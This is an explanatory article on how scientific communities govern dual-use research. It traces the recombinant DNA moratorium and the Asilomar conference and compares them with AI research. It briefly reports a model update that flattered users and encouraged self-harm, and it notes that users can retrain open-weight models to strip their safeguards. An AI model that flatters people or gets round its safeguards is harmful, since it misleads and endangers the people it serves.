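# Self-governance by scientific communities as a response to dual-use AI research

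## What does it mean for a research community to govern itself?

Self-governance in science means that researchers set and largely enforce rules or restraints on their own work without being legally required to. Scientists have mostly turned to it when new research looked dangerous and no regulator yet had rules for it. Molecular biologists did so in the 1970s, after they learned to join DNA from different species, and virologists did so in the 2010s over experiments that could make influenza more dangerous. Since about 2017, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have tried several arrangements of their own, in a field whose products can help design a vaccine or attack a computer network.

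Discussions of this record often conflate restraint by a research community, restraint by a company and regulation by a state. The three differ in who makes the rule and what happens to someone who breaks it.

### Terms

Dual-use research is done for good ends, but its results, methods or tools could also be used to cause serious harm. The World Health Organization (WHO) defines it in nearly those words for biology in its *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022), and adds that the principles apply to other sciences. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, researchers used AI models of proteins to predict which variants of the virus would spread or evade immunity. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, credits such models with speeding up vaccine development. The same predictions could help someone trying to make a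 more dangerous virus. Because this broad definition covers a great deal of ordinary science, WHO also recognises a narrower class, dual-use research of concern, which someone could easily misapply with little or no modification. Much of the disagreement over rules is about where that narrower class begins.

Self-governance can be as simple as a laboratory's own rules. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, studied "DIY-bio" laboratories, where people do biology outside universities and companies, and found that many screen applicants and require members to work in pairs or groups. Self-governance can also take the form of a voluntary code, a written set of commitments that researchers or institutions accept without legal compulsion. One example is the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, whose ten elements range from legal norms to the dissemination of findings (WHO, *Questions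 and answers on governing dual-use research*, 2026).

A moratorium is an agreed, temporary stop to a defined class of experiments or projects. Biologists called for one in 1974, the year before their conference at Asilomar in California. A gatekeeper is a body, such as a funder, journal, conference or supplier, that can enforce a code because researchers need its approval. For example, an editor acts as a gatekeeper by declining a manuscript on security grounds. Codification happens when a government or funder turns a voluntary code into a binding rule, as US authorities did when they based much of their regulation of genetic engineering on the Asilomar recommendations.

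### From informal norm to law

At the weak end of the range, a researcher leaves something out. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) is a benchmark that measures how well general-purpose language models can operate protein-design software. Its authors voluntarily withheld the specific pathogen, the properties they targeted and the scoring mechanism.

*Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on language-model agents for offensive hacking. Of these, 57% acknowledged that the work was dual-use, and 15% reported countermeasures against misuse. Among the 31 papers that acknowledged dual use, 48% offered no countermeasure, not even general defensive advice. These figures cover only what researchers wrote down. Restraint is probably somewhat more common than the 15% suggests, because 43% of the papers came without code, and some researchers may have withheld it for safety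 without saying so.

Writing a norm down makes it explicit but does not enforce it. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) observes that research communities' codes of conduct typically lack any enforcement mechanism. The DIY-bio code of ethics is a partial exception, because many DIY-bio laboratories make adherence a condition of membership, and people who lose their membership lose access to the laboratory.

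Funders have more control over researchers. In Britain, the three largest funders of life-science research jointly require applicants to consider how others might misuse their results, according to *Governance in Theory and Practice* (2018), the US National Academies' record of a workshop they held. Journal editors also have power, but they act late in the process. Michele Garfinkel of the European Molecular Biology Organization told the same workshop that if a dual-use problem is first noticed in a submitted manuscript, oversight must have failed earlier. WHO reports that many editors check manuscripts voluntarily, but that practice is inconsistent and no international standard exists for weighing the risks and benefits.

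Law is at the far end of the spectrum, since it binds people who never agreed to it. It is not obvious where self-governance ends short of law, and funders are hard to classify. Two of the three British funders are government agencies and the third is a private foundation, yet all three rely on reviewers to judge applications. One workable test is whether researchers could undo a rule by changing their own minds. A scientific society can repeal its own code, but grant-holders cannot repeal a condition that a government agency has written into their grants, so by this test the condition is not self-governance, even though no parliament passed it.

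Self-governance and state regulation overlap. In 2018, US policy on dual-use research listed 15 agents and toxins and seven categories of experiment, but relied on the lead scientist to be the first to recognize that a project fell within them. Researchers also sometimes write their own rules because they expect the state to impose harsher ones otherwise, a prospect that political scientists call the shadow of hierarchy.

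Sundaram sees this mixing as a reason not to choose between leaving scientists alone and controlling them from above, since training, laboratory habits and professional bodies also steer research. *Limiting open science?*, a review of how to govern dual-use biology, also favors involving many actors but is more pessimistic about the scientists' role. It argues that self-governance is difficult and that no single actor can manage the field, citing the recent history of gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger property (in this debate, one that makes a pathogen more dangerous).

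### Community, company and industry association

WHO defines the scientific community broadly enough to include people who work in regulation. That definition may suit a public-health framework, but it doesn't work for self-governance, because government regulation would then count as the community governing itself. Here, a research community means people at many institutions who share journals, funders and reputations.

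A kind of economy holds a research community together. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes researchers as competing for money, laboratory access and talent, and as investing effort in exchange for reputation and priority (the credit for being first). Peers can withhold these rewards to punish a member without going to court, by declining to publish, fund, hire or cite that person.

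When a company adopts a safety policy, its managers can order every employee to follow it, which no scientific society can do. But they can also rewrite the policy, and it doesn't bind the company's rivals. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) objects that under the leading laboratories' voluntary commitments, each company defines safety, tests itself against its own definition and interprets the result, while nobody outside can compel it to delay or withdraw a model.

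An industry association is a third kind of body, in which competing firms agree on a common standard. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of DNA manufacturers, publishes protocols for synthesis screening, in which manufacturers check the ordered sequence and the customer's identity.

Some evidence suggests that firms reach such agreements more easily than academics do. In *Self-Governance in Science* (2017), Maurer recounts three attempts that he advised or helped organise. Biologists who study mutations planned a shared database, but the plan began to fall apart when three of some eighty members at a meeting declared that holding the planned vote would be unethical. One dissenter among almost two hundred colleagues opposed an antiterrorism standard for synthetic biologists, who experiment with artificial DNA. DNA manufacturers, by contrast, dropped their resistance once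 the drug company AstraZeneca began to praise self-regulation, and within three months a European trade association's standard and a near-identical American one had spread around the world. Three cases told by a participant are limited evidence, but they fit his wider argument that private rules hold when market pressure backs them, as when big companies push their suppliers to adopt standards, and that academics have no large customer to please.

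Self-governance is harder for researchers who work for companies. A professor can join a moratorium by giving up her own paper, but an engineer at an AI company who wants to pause does not own the project, cannot decide whether the company releases the model, and may find that a colleague has taken over the work. Journals also have little influence over companies, which need not publish. A participant at the National Academies workshop pointed out that some private research becomes visible only through patents, though others replied that many firms had taken voluntary measures. University scientists face constraints too. Sundaram notes that a doctoral student's supervisor largely sets the direction of the work. But the student can eventually leave and study the same questions elsewhere, whereas an AI employee who leaves may lose access to the models and computers needed to study them.

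### Three ways in which AI research is dual-use

General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, answer questions and write software for whoever asks, including people who want help with an attack. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests before release could not rule out meaningful help to novices who wanted to develop biological weapons. Those results do not show that the models do help. The evidence is more direct for cyberattacks, because the companies' own security analyses describe malicious groups using AI tools to carry them out.

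Biological AI models learn from biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, to predict or design biological molecules or genomes. Tomašev and colleagues mention genome models that researchers have used to design bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and may help against antibiotic-resistant infections. Designing a helpful virus is uncomfortably close to designing a harmful one, and many of the tools are public. Of 57 advanced tools that *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* discusses, 82.5% had at least one open-source component, and 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. A designed virus can't infect anyone until someone makes its DNA, so DNA manufacturers can act as gatekeepers.

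The third kind of dual use comes from what researchers publish. A paper can describe a method that others can repeat, and a developer can release a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which are enough to run it. This kind overlaps with the other two because researchers may publish a language model or a biological design tool. The three kinds also compound one another. The ABLE benchmark's results suggest that leading language models lower the barriers to protein design by finding the right tool for the user and then operating it.

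### Why a file is harder to contain than an organism

An experimental organism is kept in a limited number of freezers and dishes. Containment means physical or biological measures that stop it from escaping the laboratory or surviving outside it. Staff can lock the room, work with a strain too weak to live elsewhere, and destroy the stock when the project ends.

Almost none of this applies to a file of weights. Copying the file is easy and leaves the original in place, so nobody knows how many copies exist. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI models. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company was able to return to an earlier version because the model ran on computers it controlled. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b,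 because it published the weights, and the model had over 3 million downloads a month when the paper was written. Users can also switch off external filters and retrain the model to remove its safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that one person's modified copy can then reach many others. The developer has no way to see this happen.

In some respects, a published model is less dangerous than an escaped virus. It cannot multiply unaided, and the largest models require expensive hardware and skill, so they are a risk mainly in the hands of well-resourced attackers. But for anyone who hopes to restrain research, the most important difference is that a decision to publish weights is final, whereas biologists can lift a moratorium and impose it again. Casper and colleagues therefore propose staged deployment (also called staged release), in which a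 developer first gives partial or restricted access and watches for misuse. They also cite estimates that the best open models trail the closed ones by 6 to 12 months, which suggests that one developer's refusal to publish gains about that much time. However, withholding weights also prevents outsiders from doing safety research that requires an open model.

### The collective-action problem

Suppose every laboratory in a field would be safer if none of them carried out a certain experiment. Each still gains by going ahead while the others hold back, because it gets credit for being first and wins the next grant. Each also has reason to fear that a rival is thinking the same thing. A laboratory that refrains alone loses the result without preventing the experiment. So researchers who all prefer restraint may do the work anyway. Defection means doing work that a code or moratorium asks everyone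 to refrain from.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026), drawing on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, holds that voluntary norms work well when people can see the harm defection causes and when those who comply soon benefit themselves. Restraint in dual-use research meets both conditions poorly. Defectors can often work unseen, and the benefit of restraint is an avoided disaster, shared among people who will never know of it. Copying adds to the problem, because even if ninety-nine laboratories withhold a model, the hundredth can publish an equivalent.

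Even when most scientists mean well, a code has to give them some assurance that others are complying and impose some penalty on those who are not. Maurer found that the great majority of the mutation biologists wanted their shared project to succeed, and in Garfinkel's experience, researchers want to do the right thing but have little time to think about dual use.

### A sequence for following the cases

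Attempts at self-governance tend to pass through recognisable stages:

1. Alarm: somebody, often an insider, argues that a line of work could do serious harm.
2. Moratorium or delay: researchers stop the work, or hold back a result, to gain time.
3. Meeting: the field, or a selected part of it, argues over what to allow. Who gets an invitation matters a good deal.
4. Written rules: the participants turn their agreement into guidelines or a code.
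5. Enforcement by gatekeepers: funders, editors, conferences or suppliers begin to refuse those who do not comply.
6. Codification or decay: a government or funder makes the rules binding, or people gradually stop following them.

This pattern is only a rough guide. It fits molecular biology best because it was drawn from that field, and other fields skip stages or repeat them. Academic publishers, for instance, issued rules on disclosing the use of AI within months of ChatGPT's release, without first declaring a moratorium, and then got stuck at enforcement. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) calls such disclosure impossible to police. Taking one famous episode as the template is also risky. Maurer writes that he never met a scientist who came to the subject knowing much more than the word "Asilomar", and he thinks that communities ignorant of their own history waste their time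 reinventing bad ideas.

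## How did molecular biologists stop and restart recombinant DNA research?

The events that led to the Asilomar conference of 1975 began in 1971, when Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned an experiment with SV40, a virus that infects monkeys and causes tumours in hamsters. Berg wondered whether the virus could carry a foreign gene into animal cells, and his group prepared to join its DNA to genes from the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*). The result would be recombinant DNA, a molecule that researchers assemble from the DNA of different organisms.

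*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) gives a detailed account of what happened next. Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, from 1975 to 1981. He issued the rules that resulted, so he had a stake in how the events were seen. But he worked from the conference tapes and the archives, and interviewed people who had voted on both sides.

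### From one laboratory to a public letter

In June 1971 Berg's graduate student Janet Mertz described the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and SV40 can make cultured human cells look like tumour cells, so the modified bacteria might carry the virus's genes into laboratory workers. Nobody knew whether SV40 harmed humans. It had contaminated some batches of polio vaccine, and many people who received the vaccine had antibodies to the virus.

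Berg consulted other colleagues, and that autumn he told his group to postpone putting the hybrid DNA into *E. coli*. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, however, he had never planned to put the hybrid into bacteria deliberately. Either way, Berg's decision applied only to his own laboratory.

At about the same time, Andrew Lewis, a virologist at NIH, tried to set conditions for sharing his hybrids of SV40 and a respiratory virus. The hybrids could reproduce on their own, and he didn't want to hand them over unless recipients acknowledged the possible hazard and took precautions. James Watson, by then director of Cold Spring Harbor, told him there were several ways to force him to share them. NIH eventually backed Lewis and made recipients sign a memorandum. But Lewis had no control over the samples once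 he had mailed them, and according to Fredrickson, a number of those who signed did not keep to the memorandum.

Berg also organised a meeting at Asilomar in January 1973, where about 100 scientists discussed the hazards of tumour viruses. They found no evidence that any known virus caused cancer in humans. Some were already worried about the cost of new safety facilities.

Meanwhile, recombinant DNA had become much easier to make. Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco had found an enzyme that cuts DNA and leaves "sticky" ends, so any two pieces it has cut fit together. Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford used it to combine two plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. Each plasmid carried resistance to a different antibiotic. When Boyer described the work in June 1973 at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids, an informal meeting of specialists in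 New Hampshire, somebody called out, "Now we can combine any DNA."

With only half a day of the conference left, two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, to schedule a discussion of the hazards. After about half an hour of discussion, the remaining participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, to set up a committee. They also agreed to publish the request.

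In an early draft, Singer and Söll (1973) wrote that certain hybrid molecules "are potentially hazardous" to laboratory workers and the public. In the final letter, they wrote more cautiously that the experiments might advance knowledge and relieve human disease, but that some hybrids might prove hazardous. *Science* published the letter in September. Publication probably mattered more than the wording, because it spread the concern beyond the field. By October, the British weekly The Spectator (1973) was telling its readers about the letter and describing the risks as hypothetical.

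### What the letter of July 1974 asked for

The Academy put Berg in charge. He and six colleagues met for a day at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974. Berg later recalled one of them, Norton Zinder, saying that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments. They did so in July in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), a letter to *Science* with eleven signatures.

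Berg and his co-signatories asked scientists around the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment. Type 1 would give strains of bacteria antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins that those strains did not already have, or would create new combinations of resistance to clinically useful antibiotics. Type 2 would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria or to the DNA of other viruses.

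They treated a third class of experiment more leniently. Scientists should "carefully weigh" plans to join animal DNA to the DNA of plasmids or bacterial viruses, because animal cells often contain sequences that also occur in tumour viruses. The moratorium therefore never covered all recombinant DNA research, although people often describe it as if it did.

In the letter, the signatories also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. These requests provided a way to end the pause. The signatories admitted that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that scientists might have to postpone or even abandon worthwhile work.

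Berg had picked mostly tumour virus researchers for the meeting, and Cohen, who worked on plasmids, arrived the day after it to find that nobody there had represented his field. According to the journalist John Lear, whose account Fredrickson repeats, Cohen threatened to publish his own letter with Boyer, and Berg then invited him to sign the group's letter. Boyer and two more Stanford scientists also signed. Cohen and Boyer were the two men best placed to do the type 1 experiments, so the appeal became much more credible once they had publicly given them up. The Academy's president, Philip Handler, did not want the letter to look like private correspondence, and the Academy's reviewers helped turn what had read like a personal sacrifice into a call to the whole profession.

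Reactions varied. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum pledging to stop his own type 1 work and arguing for tighter restrictions. Ephraim Anderson, who had handled epidemics of gut infections for Britain's public health laboratories, was furious, partly because *Nature* had dropped a word from its version, making it seem to ban research he had done for years. Still, the National Library of Medicine reports that everyone observed the moratorium, and *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of AI, reports the same.

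### Who came to Asilomar

The conference met from 24 to 27 February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, lists 155 participants, with 83 from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the news media. (Fredrickson lists 16 journalists.) The organisers invited people the session chairs had chosen, people who were doing or considering recombinant DNA work, and experts on the hazards. Berg decided the final list. Journalists could attend on condition that they filed no stories until the conference ended.

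This selection left out many people. The organisers did not seek official representatives of any agency. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, regretted the absence of ecologists with a global view. Anderson complained that hardly anyone in the room had handled dangerous germs, and he once made members of a working group admit this by a show of hands. Critics at Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent an open letter saying they doubted that molecular biologists could regulate the field wisely by themselves and wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a part in the decision. One signatory, the geneticist Jonathan Beckwith, had been invited but did not attend. The participants never formally discussed the letter at the conference.

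Grace notes that the organisers also explicitly excluded military uses and the genetic engineering of humans, which left the risk of accident. People who do the experiments know more about accidents than most outsiders do, but they have no special authority on whether anyone should alter human genes. The narrow agenda made agreement easier to reach but left the excluded questions unsettled.

### Three working groups and a session with lawyers

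Three working groups were asked to prepare recommendations before the conference, and they interpreted the task very differently. The group on plasmids and bacterial viruses, under Richard Novick, wrote a long report that classified many kinds of experiment and proposed safeguards for each. The animal-virus group misunderstood the schedule and discovered only on the evening before the opening that it should already have finished. After dinner, its members wrote a one-page statement proposing that most work resume under existing rules for tumour viruses. Lewis, the only dissenter, added a page asking that such work wait for safer carriers for the DNA. A day later, all the group's members signed an amended report in which they accepted the need for weakened organisms.

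The third group, led by Donald Brown, dealt with DNA from animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus. It proposed three main classes of hazard, with subclasses, and put all "shotgun" experiments in the highest class. In a shotgun experiment, researchers cut up an organism's entire DNA and insert the fragments at random, without knowing what each one does. Participants were dismayed because few laboratories had the facilities the group wanted for this work.

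Some participants thought the restrictions went too far. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate in genetics, warned that Novick's recommendations could turn into legislation. Watson, who had signed the letter of July 1974, called for ending the moratorium without adopting the plasmid group's categorical restrictions. Singer immediately asked him what had changed in six months.

On the third evening, a panel of lawyers spoke. Daniel Singer, Maxine Singer's husband, reminded the scientists that the public was paying for their research and would want a say in it. Alexander Capron told them that some regulation was necessary. Roger Dworkin explained how an injured laboratory worker or member of the public might sue them for negligence or under strict liability, which can require a defendant to pay damages even if they were not careless. He also suggested that the secretary of labor might gain final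 authority over their experiments.

Fredrickson believes that this session united the scientists in wanting to show the world they could finish what they had begun. It also persuaded the organising committee, which worked on its draft through that night, that the draft had to be definitive. The shadow of hierarchy was explicit here, as lawyers described the courts and agencies that would step in. It is harder to know how much difference this made, because most participants already wanted to resume work and the technical idea that allowed them to do so had come up the day before.

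### How the conference reached agreement

On the last morning, the participants received the draft the committee had written overnight and had until noon to deal with it. Berg wanted to avoid a series of votes, but Sydney Brenner, a Cambridge molecular biologist on the committee, proposed a show of hands on one sentence: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." An overwhelming majority supported it. The participants disagreed much more over the details, and one man protested that the committee had "prostituted" his working group's report.

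As the lunch bell rang, Berg asked for a vote on the whole document as a provisional statement. Cohen objected that he could not support something whose wording he had not seen. An observer counted about four hands against, including Cohen's, Watson's and Lederberg's. Waclaw Szybalski and Kourilsky later said they had also voted no, which would make five.

The organisers reported nearly unanimous acceptance, which seems fair as a description of support for the principle, but the vote is weaker evidence of agreement on the details. Anderson, one of the conference's harshest critics, told Fredrickson that he had voted yes because he hadn't had time to consider all the issues and so couldn't be completely negative. The committee also redrafted the text afterwards, taking account of the votes and written comments. The opposition in the room came mainly from people who wanted fewer restrictions.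 Apart from Lewis and a few other cautious participants, most people who wanted more restrictions weren't there.

The final statement, which scientists around the world read, explained what precautions to take but included no procedure for checking that anyone took them, an omission that mattered later. The draft had a section on monitoring compliance, but the participants never discussed it. Berg and colleagues cut the section, partly because it suited mainly American institutions, and attached a possible monitoring scheme to their report as an appendix.

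### Matching containment to risk

In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) made one central recommendation, that researchers make containment an essential part of an experiment's design and match its effectiveness as closely as possible to the estimated risk. They expected the first risk estimates to be "difficult and intuitive" and wanted protection to be strictest at the beginning, then adjusted as knowledge improved.

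They described four levels of risk (minimal, low, moderate and high), each with its own precautions. At the minimal level, researchers would follow ordinary clinical laboratory practice, including disinfecting promptly and not eating or smoking. At the high level, they would work behind airlocks and shower before leaving. The recommendations still ruled out some experiments at every level. The table compares the requests of July 1974 with the recommendations of 1975.

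| Type of experiment | Letter of July 1974 | Asilomar statement, 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance | Defer | Moderate or high containment where the bacteria already cause human disease |
| Adding toxin genes to bacteria | Defer | Defer |
| Joining animal-virus DNA to DNA that copies itself in bacteria | Defer | Moderate containment, usually with a weakened host |
| Joining animal DNA to DNA that copies itself in bacteria | Weigh carefully | Moderate containment and a weakened host for warm-blooded animals; mostly low containment for others |
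| Copying DNA from highly dangerous germs | No separate category | Defer |
| Growing more than 10 litres of culture that can make harmful products | No separate category | Defer |

The conference replaced the moratorium with rules that allowed most of the work under conditions and kept a shorter list of prohibitions. The rules for animal DNA were stricter than in 1974, when scientists had been asked only to think carefully before doing such work.

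Suppose researchers want to study a mouse gene but don't know where in the mouse's DNA it lies. They plan a shotgun experiment, in which they will insert random fragments of the DNA into bacteria and search for the right one. Under the Asilomar scheme, they first ask where the DNA comes from. Berg and colleagues thought the DNA of warm-blooded animals, such as mice, was more likely than other animals' DNA to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. The experiment therefore requires moderate containment: gloves, safety cabinets, filters on the vacuum lines and lower air pressure inside the laboratory than outside. It also requires bacteria and carrier DNA that have little ability to multiply outside the laboratory.

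Once the researchers have found and fully characterised the fragment, they may use ordinary carrier DNA at the moderate level if the fragment contains nothing that could cause cancer. They may then move to a low-risk laboratory when safer carriers become available. A frog gene could have started at the low level, with the safest available host. If the gene makes a dangerous toxin, however, the researchers may not copy it at all for the time being. The rules for the same technique thus depend on the source of the DNA and what people know about it.

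NIH turned this scheme into a more detailed one in 1976. For each type of experiment, its guidelines set two levels of containment, one physical and one biological. The National Library of Medicine describes the physical levels as follows:

- P1: standard microbiological practice.
- P2: a few extra precautions, such as avoiding procedures that release fine droplets.
- P3: lower air pressure throughout the laboratory, so that air flows in and not out.
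- P4: airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving, as for the most dangerous known germs.

The biological levels take their name from *E. coli* K-12, a strain that biologists had grown in laboratories for decades:

- EK1: the standard K-12 strain, which is unlikely to colonise the human bowel.
- EK2: a K-12 strain with genetic changes that leave, on average, only one bacterium in 100 million able to survive outside the laboratory.
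- EK3: an EK2 strain that researchers have also tested for safety by feeding it to animals.

Under these guidelines, the mouse researchers would look up their type of experiment and find that it required both a P level and an EK level, so a well-built laboratory alone would not be enough.

### Why weakened bacteria made agreement possible

For the first day and a half at Asilomar, the participants argued about dangers that nobody could measure. A scientist who feared a cancer epidemic and one who thought the fear absurd could not settle the matter with data, because the experiments that might provide it were among those suspected of being dangerous. Their argument reflected different values, since they disagreed about how much risk to other people new knowledge is worth and who may decide.

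On the second afternoon, Brenner led a session on biological containment, the use of organisms that could not survive if they escaped. The idea was not completely new, but it changed the argument, because the gene a bacterium carries matters much less if the bacterium almost always dies outside the laboratory. Two scientists who disagreed about the gene's danger could still agree on how many bacteria must die, and they could test whether that many did. At the EK2 standard, a spill of ten billion bacteria would leave about a hundred survivors.

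Molecular biologists also knew how to design safer hosts and carriers. That same night, a group of specialists in bacterial viruses drafted a design for a safer carrier by morning. Other participants held unscheduled workshops on weaker plasmids and hosts, which the organisers said helped produce the near-unanimous vote. Berg and colleagues wrote that proven improvements in hosts and carriers could justify relaxing the physical requirements, so a laboratory might use a better bacterium instead of building a more expensive room. Participants agreed to make the improved strains freely available.

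The solution had weaknesses, some of which its supporters acknowledged. The organisers wrote that scientists knew little about how long laboratory bacteria survive in the outside world, and that researchers must rigorously test a "disarmed" strain before relying on it. A bacterium might pass its plasmid to a hardier one before dying, so they wanted both hosts that could not survive outside the laboratory and carriers that could not spread to other bacteria. Most of the safer strains did not yet exist when the participants voted, so experiments that required them could not resume until somebody had built and tested one.

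The standard of one survivor in 100 million was a judgment about acceptable risk as well as a laboratory specification. Biological containment let the participants make that judgment without first agreeing on how dangerous the genes were. It did not address Science for the People's objection that scientists were deciding alone.

### How the code acquired force

The moratorium had depended on reputation and goodwill, but on 28 February 1975, the day after the conference, NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee held its first meeting and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories in the United States. The scientists who signed the 1974 letter had themselves asked for this committee.

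American self-governance, in the strict sense that researchers could undo a rule by changing their own minds, had lasted only about seven months. After that, a scientist who disliked the rules had to persuade a government funder to change them. But scientists still had a large part in writing them. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* reports that Fredrickson saw no need for a new regulator, because researchers already accepted decisions by panels of NIH experts. To avoid charges of secrecy, he opened the committee's meetings to the public and published the transcripts.

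The committee's members worked intensively on permanent guidelines for a year and a half, Singer wrote in late 1976. They sent their proposal to Fredrickson in December 1975, and in February 1976 he convened a wider advisory meeting that included people from outside science. The National Institutes of Health (NIH, 1976) released the guidelines on 23 June, with immediate effect for its own laboratories, grantees and contractors. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. This is a little surprising, since scientists' rules might be expected to soften as officials and researchers negotiate. But Asilomar had started the process cautiously, and the public attention that followed gave NIH good reason to remain cautious.

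Three arrangements gave the guidelines force. NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withdraw its support. The Advisory Committee kept the rules under review, so researchers could argue for changing restrictions they thought excessive. Local biosafety committees oversaw the work at universities. Since 1966, institutions with NIH funding had already needed a local board to approve experiments on patients, and Fredrickson notes that a similar requirement for recombinant DNA followed Asilomar.

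At first the guidelines bound only research that NIH supported. Fredrickson persuaded President Gerald Ford to establish a committee of federal agencies, which agreed that the other agencies would also require the researchers they funded to comply. The guidelines were not law, but an agency could enforce them on anyone who took federal money (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Companies that paid for their own research were not bound, and NIH could only expect them to follow the guidelines voluntarily.

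Other countries had begun to act before the guidelines existed. In Britain, a working party under Lord Ashby reported to Parliament in January 1975, a month before Asilomar, and by 1991 the country had a statutory authority for the field. The Soviet delegation at Asilomar said it agreed with the consensus. France went furthest at the start. In the summer of 1974, soon after the Berg letter, its government research agency imposed a similar moratorium through its review of grants, so French scientists who depended on those grants had less choice about pausing than the Americans who had proposed it. A committee of experts later used the Asilomar recommendations to set safety limits.

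## Did researchers keep to the recombinant DNA rules, and what did the rules leave out?

In January 1977, seven months after NIH released its guidelines, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco broke them. Such cases seem to have been rare. Robert Cook-Deegan reports only two known violations in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for the US bioethics commission. A newspaper report from San Diego adds another. The true number may be higher, because most of the known cases came to light through outsiders or rumour.

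### An uncertified plasmid in San Francisco

Axel Ullrich, a German postdoctoral researcher at UCSF, wanted to copy the rat insulin gene in bacteria, as did several rival groups. The best plasmid for this was pBR322, a new one from Herbert Boyer's laboratory at the same university. NIH's advisory committee provisionally approved it in January 1977 but wanted more safety data, and the guidelines barred its use until the NIH director certified it. Boyer telephoned his laboratory from Miami with news of the approval, a colleague there told Ullrich, and Ullrich began work. He had been in the United States for six months and apparently didn't know that approval was different from certification. Peter Seeburg also used pBR322, to copy the rat growth hormone gene.

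Up to this point the researchers had made an honest mistake, and the NIH office in charge admitted it was "desperately understaffed". Their later conduct is harder to excuse. On 4 February they learned at a laboratory meeting that NIH had not certified the plasmid. They made no new copies, but they kept growing and examining the bacteria they already had until at least 3 March. In mid-March William Rutter, the department head, telephoned NIH's deputy director, and Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March. Rutter later testified that he had handled the call so as "to convey the fact, but not to create a need to disclose".

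Ullrich repeated the experiment with an older plasmid, which NIH certified in April. In May his superiors announced the result at a press conference without mentioning the first attempt. The chairman of the university's biosafety committee heard about it that month only through rumours from a technician. The NIH office responsible for recombinant DNA apparently knew nothing until September, when Nicholas Wade, a reporter for *Science*, called to ask about it. After his article appeared, The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that scientists were wondering how the group had finished so quickly when similar experiments were taking a Harvard group much longer. The Senate held hearings in November. UCSF and NIH investigated and took no further action.

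A patent suit between the University of California and the drug company Eli Lilly later produced a less forgiving account, which Cook-Deegan reprints. In 1995 the trial judge found that the researchers had knowingly broken the guidelines after 4 February, had kept purified DNA from the first experiment, and had published data from it as if they had used the certified plasmid. Rutter and Howard Goodman, who ran the laboratory, testified that they had destroyed all the DNA, but the judge did not believe them. Goodman's notes of a call to the biotechnology company Genentech on 15 March 1977 include the words "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet." The judge ruled that the researchers' conduct made the patent unenforceable. An appeals court reversed that ruling on the ground that the choice of plasmid would not have mattered to a patent examiner, so the reversal did not clear the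 researchers of breaking the safety rules.

The breach endangered nobody. Tests that May showed that pBR322 in weakened bacteria was among the safest combinations available, and NIH certified it in July. Ullrich had switched to a less safe plasmid to comply with the rules. But self-policing worked badly, since several senior scientists knew of the violation for about six months and none formally reported it to NIH.

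### Harvard, San Diego and Los Angeles

Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School had served on the committee that wrote the guidelines, and he openly called the dangers imaginary. Soon after the UCSF story broke, the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, learned through a freedom-of-information request that NIH had no formal agreement on file for his experiments. His recombinant DNA grants stayed frozen for five months while Harvard and NIH investigated. They concluded that his laboratory had never broken the rules. Cook-Deegan blames a bureaucratic tangle for which NIH, Harvard and Thomas shared responsibility. Thomas did admit to misleading Harvard's biosafety committee by telling it that NIH was withholding his grants until the committee approved his laboratory.

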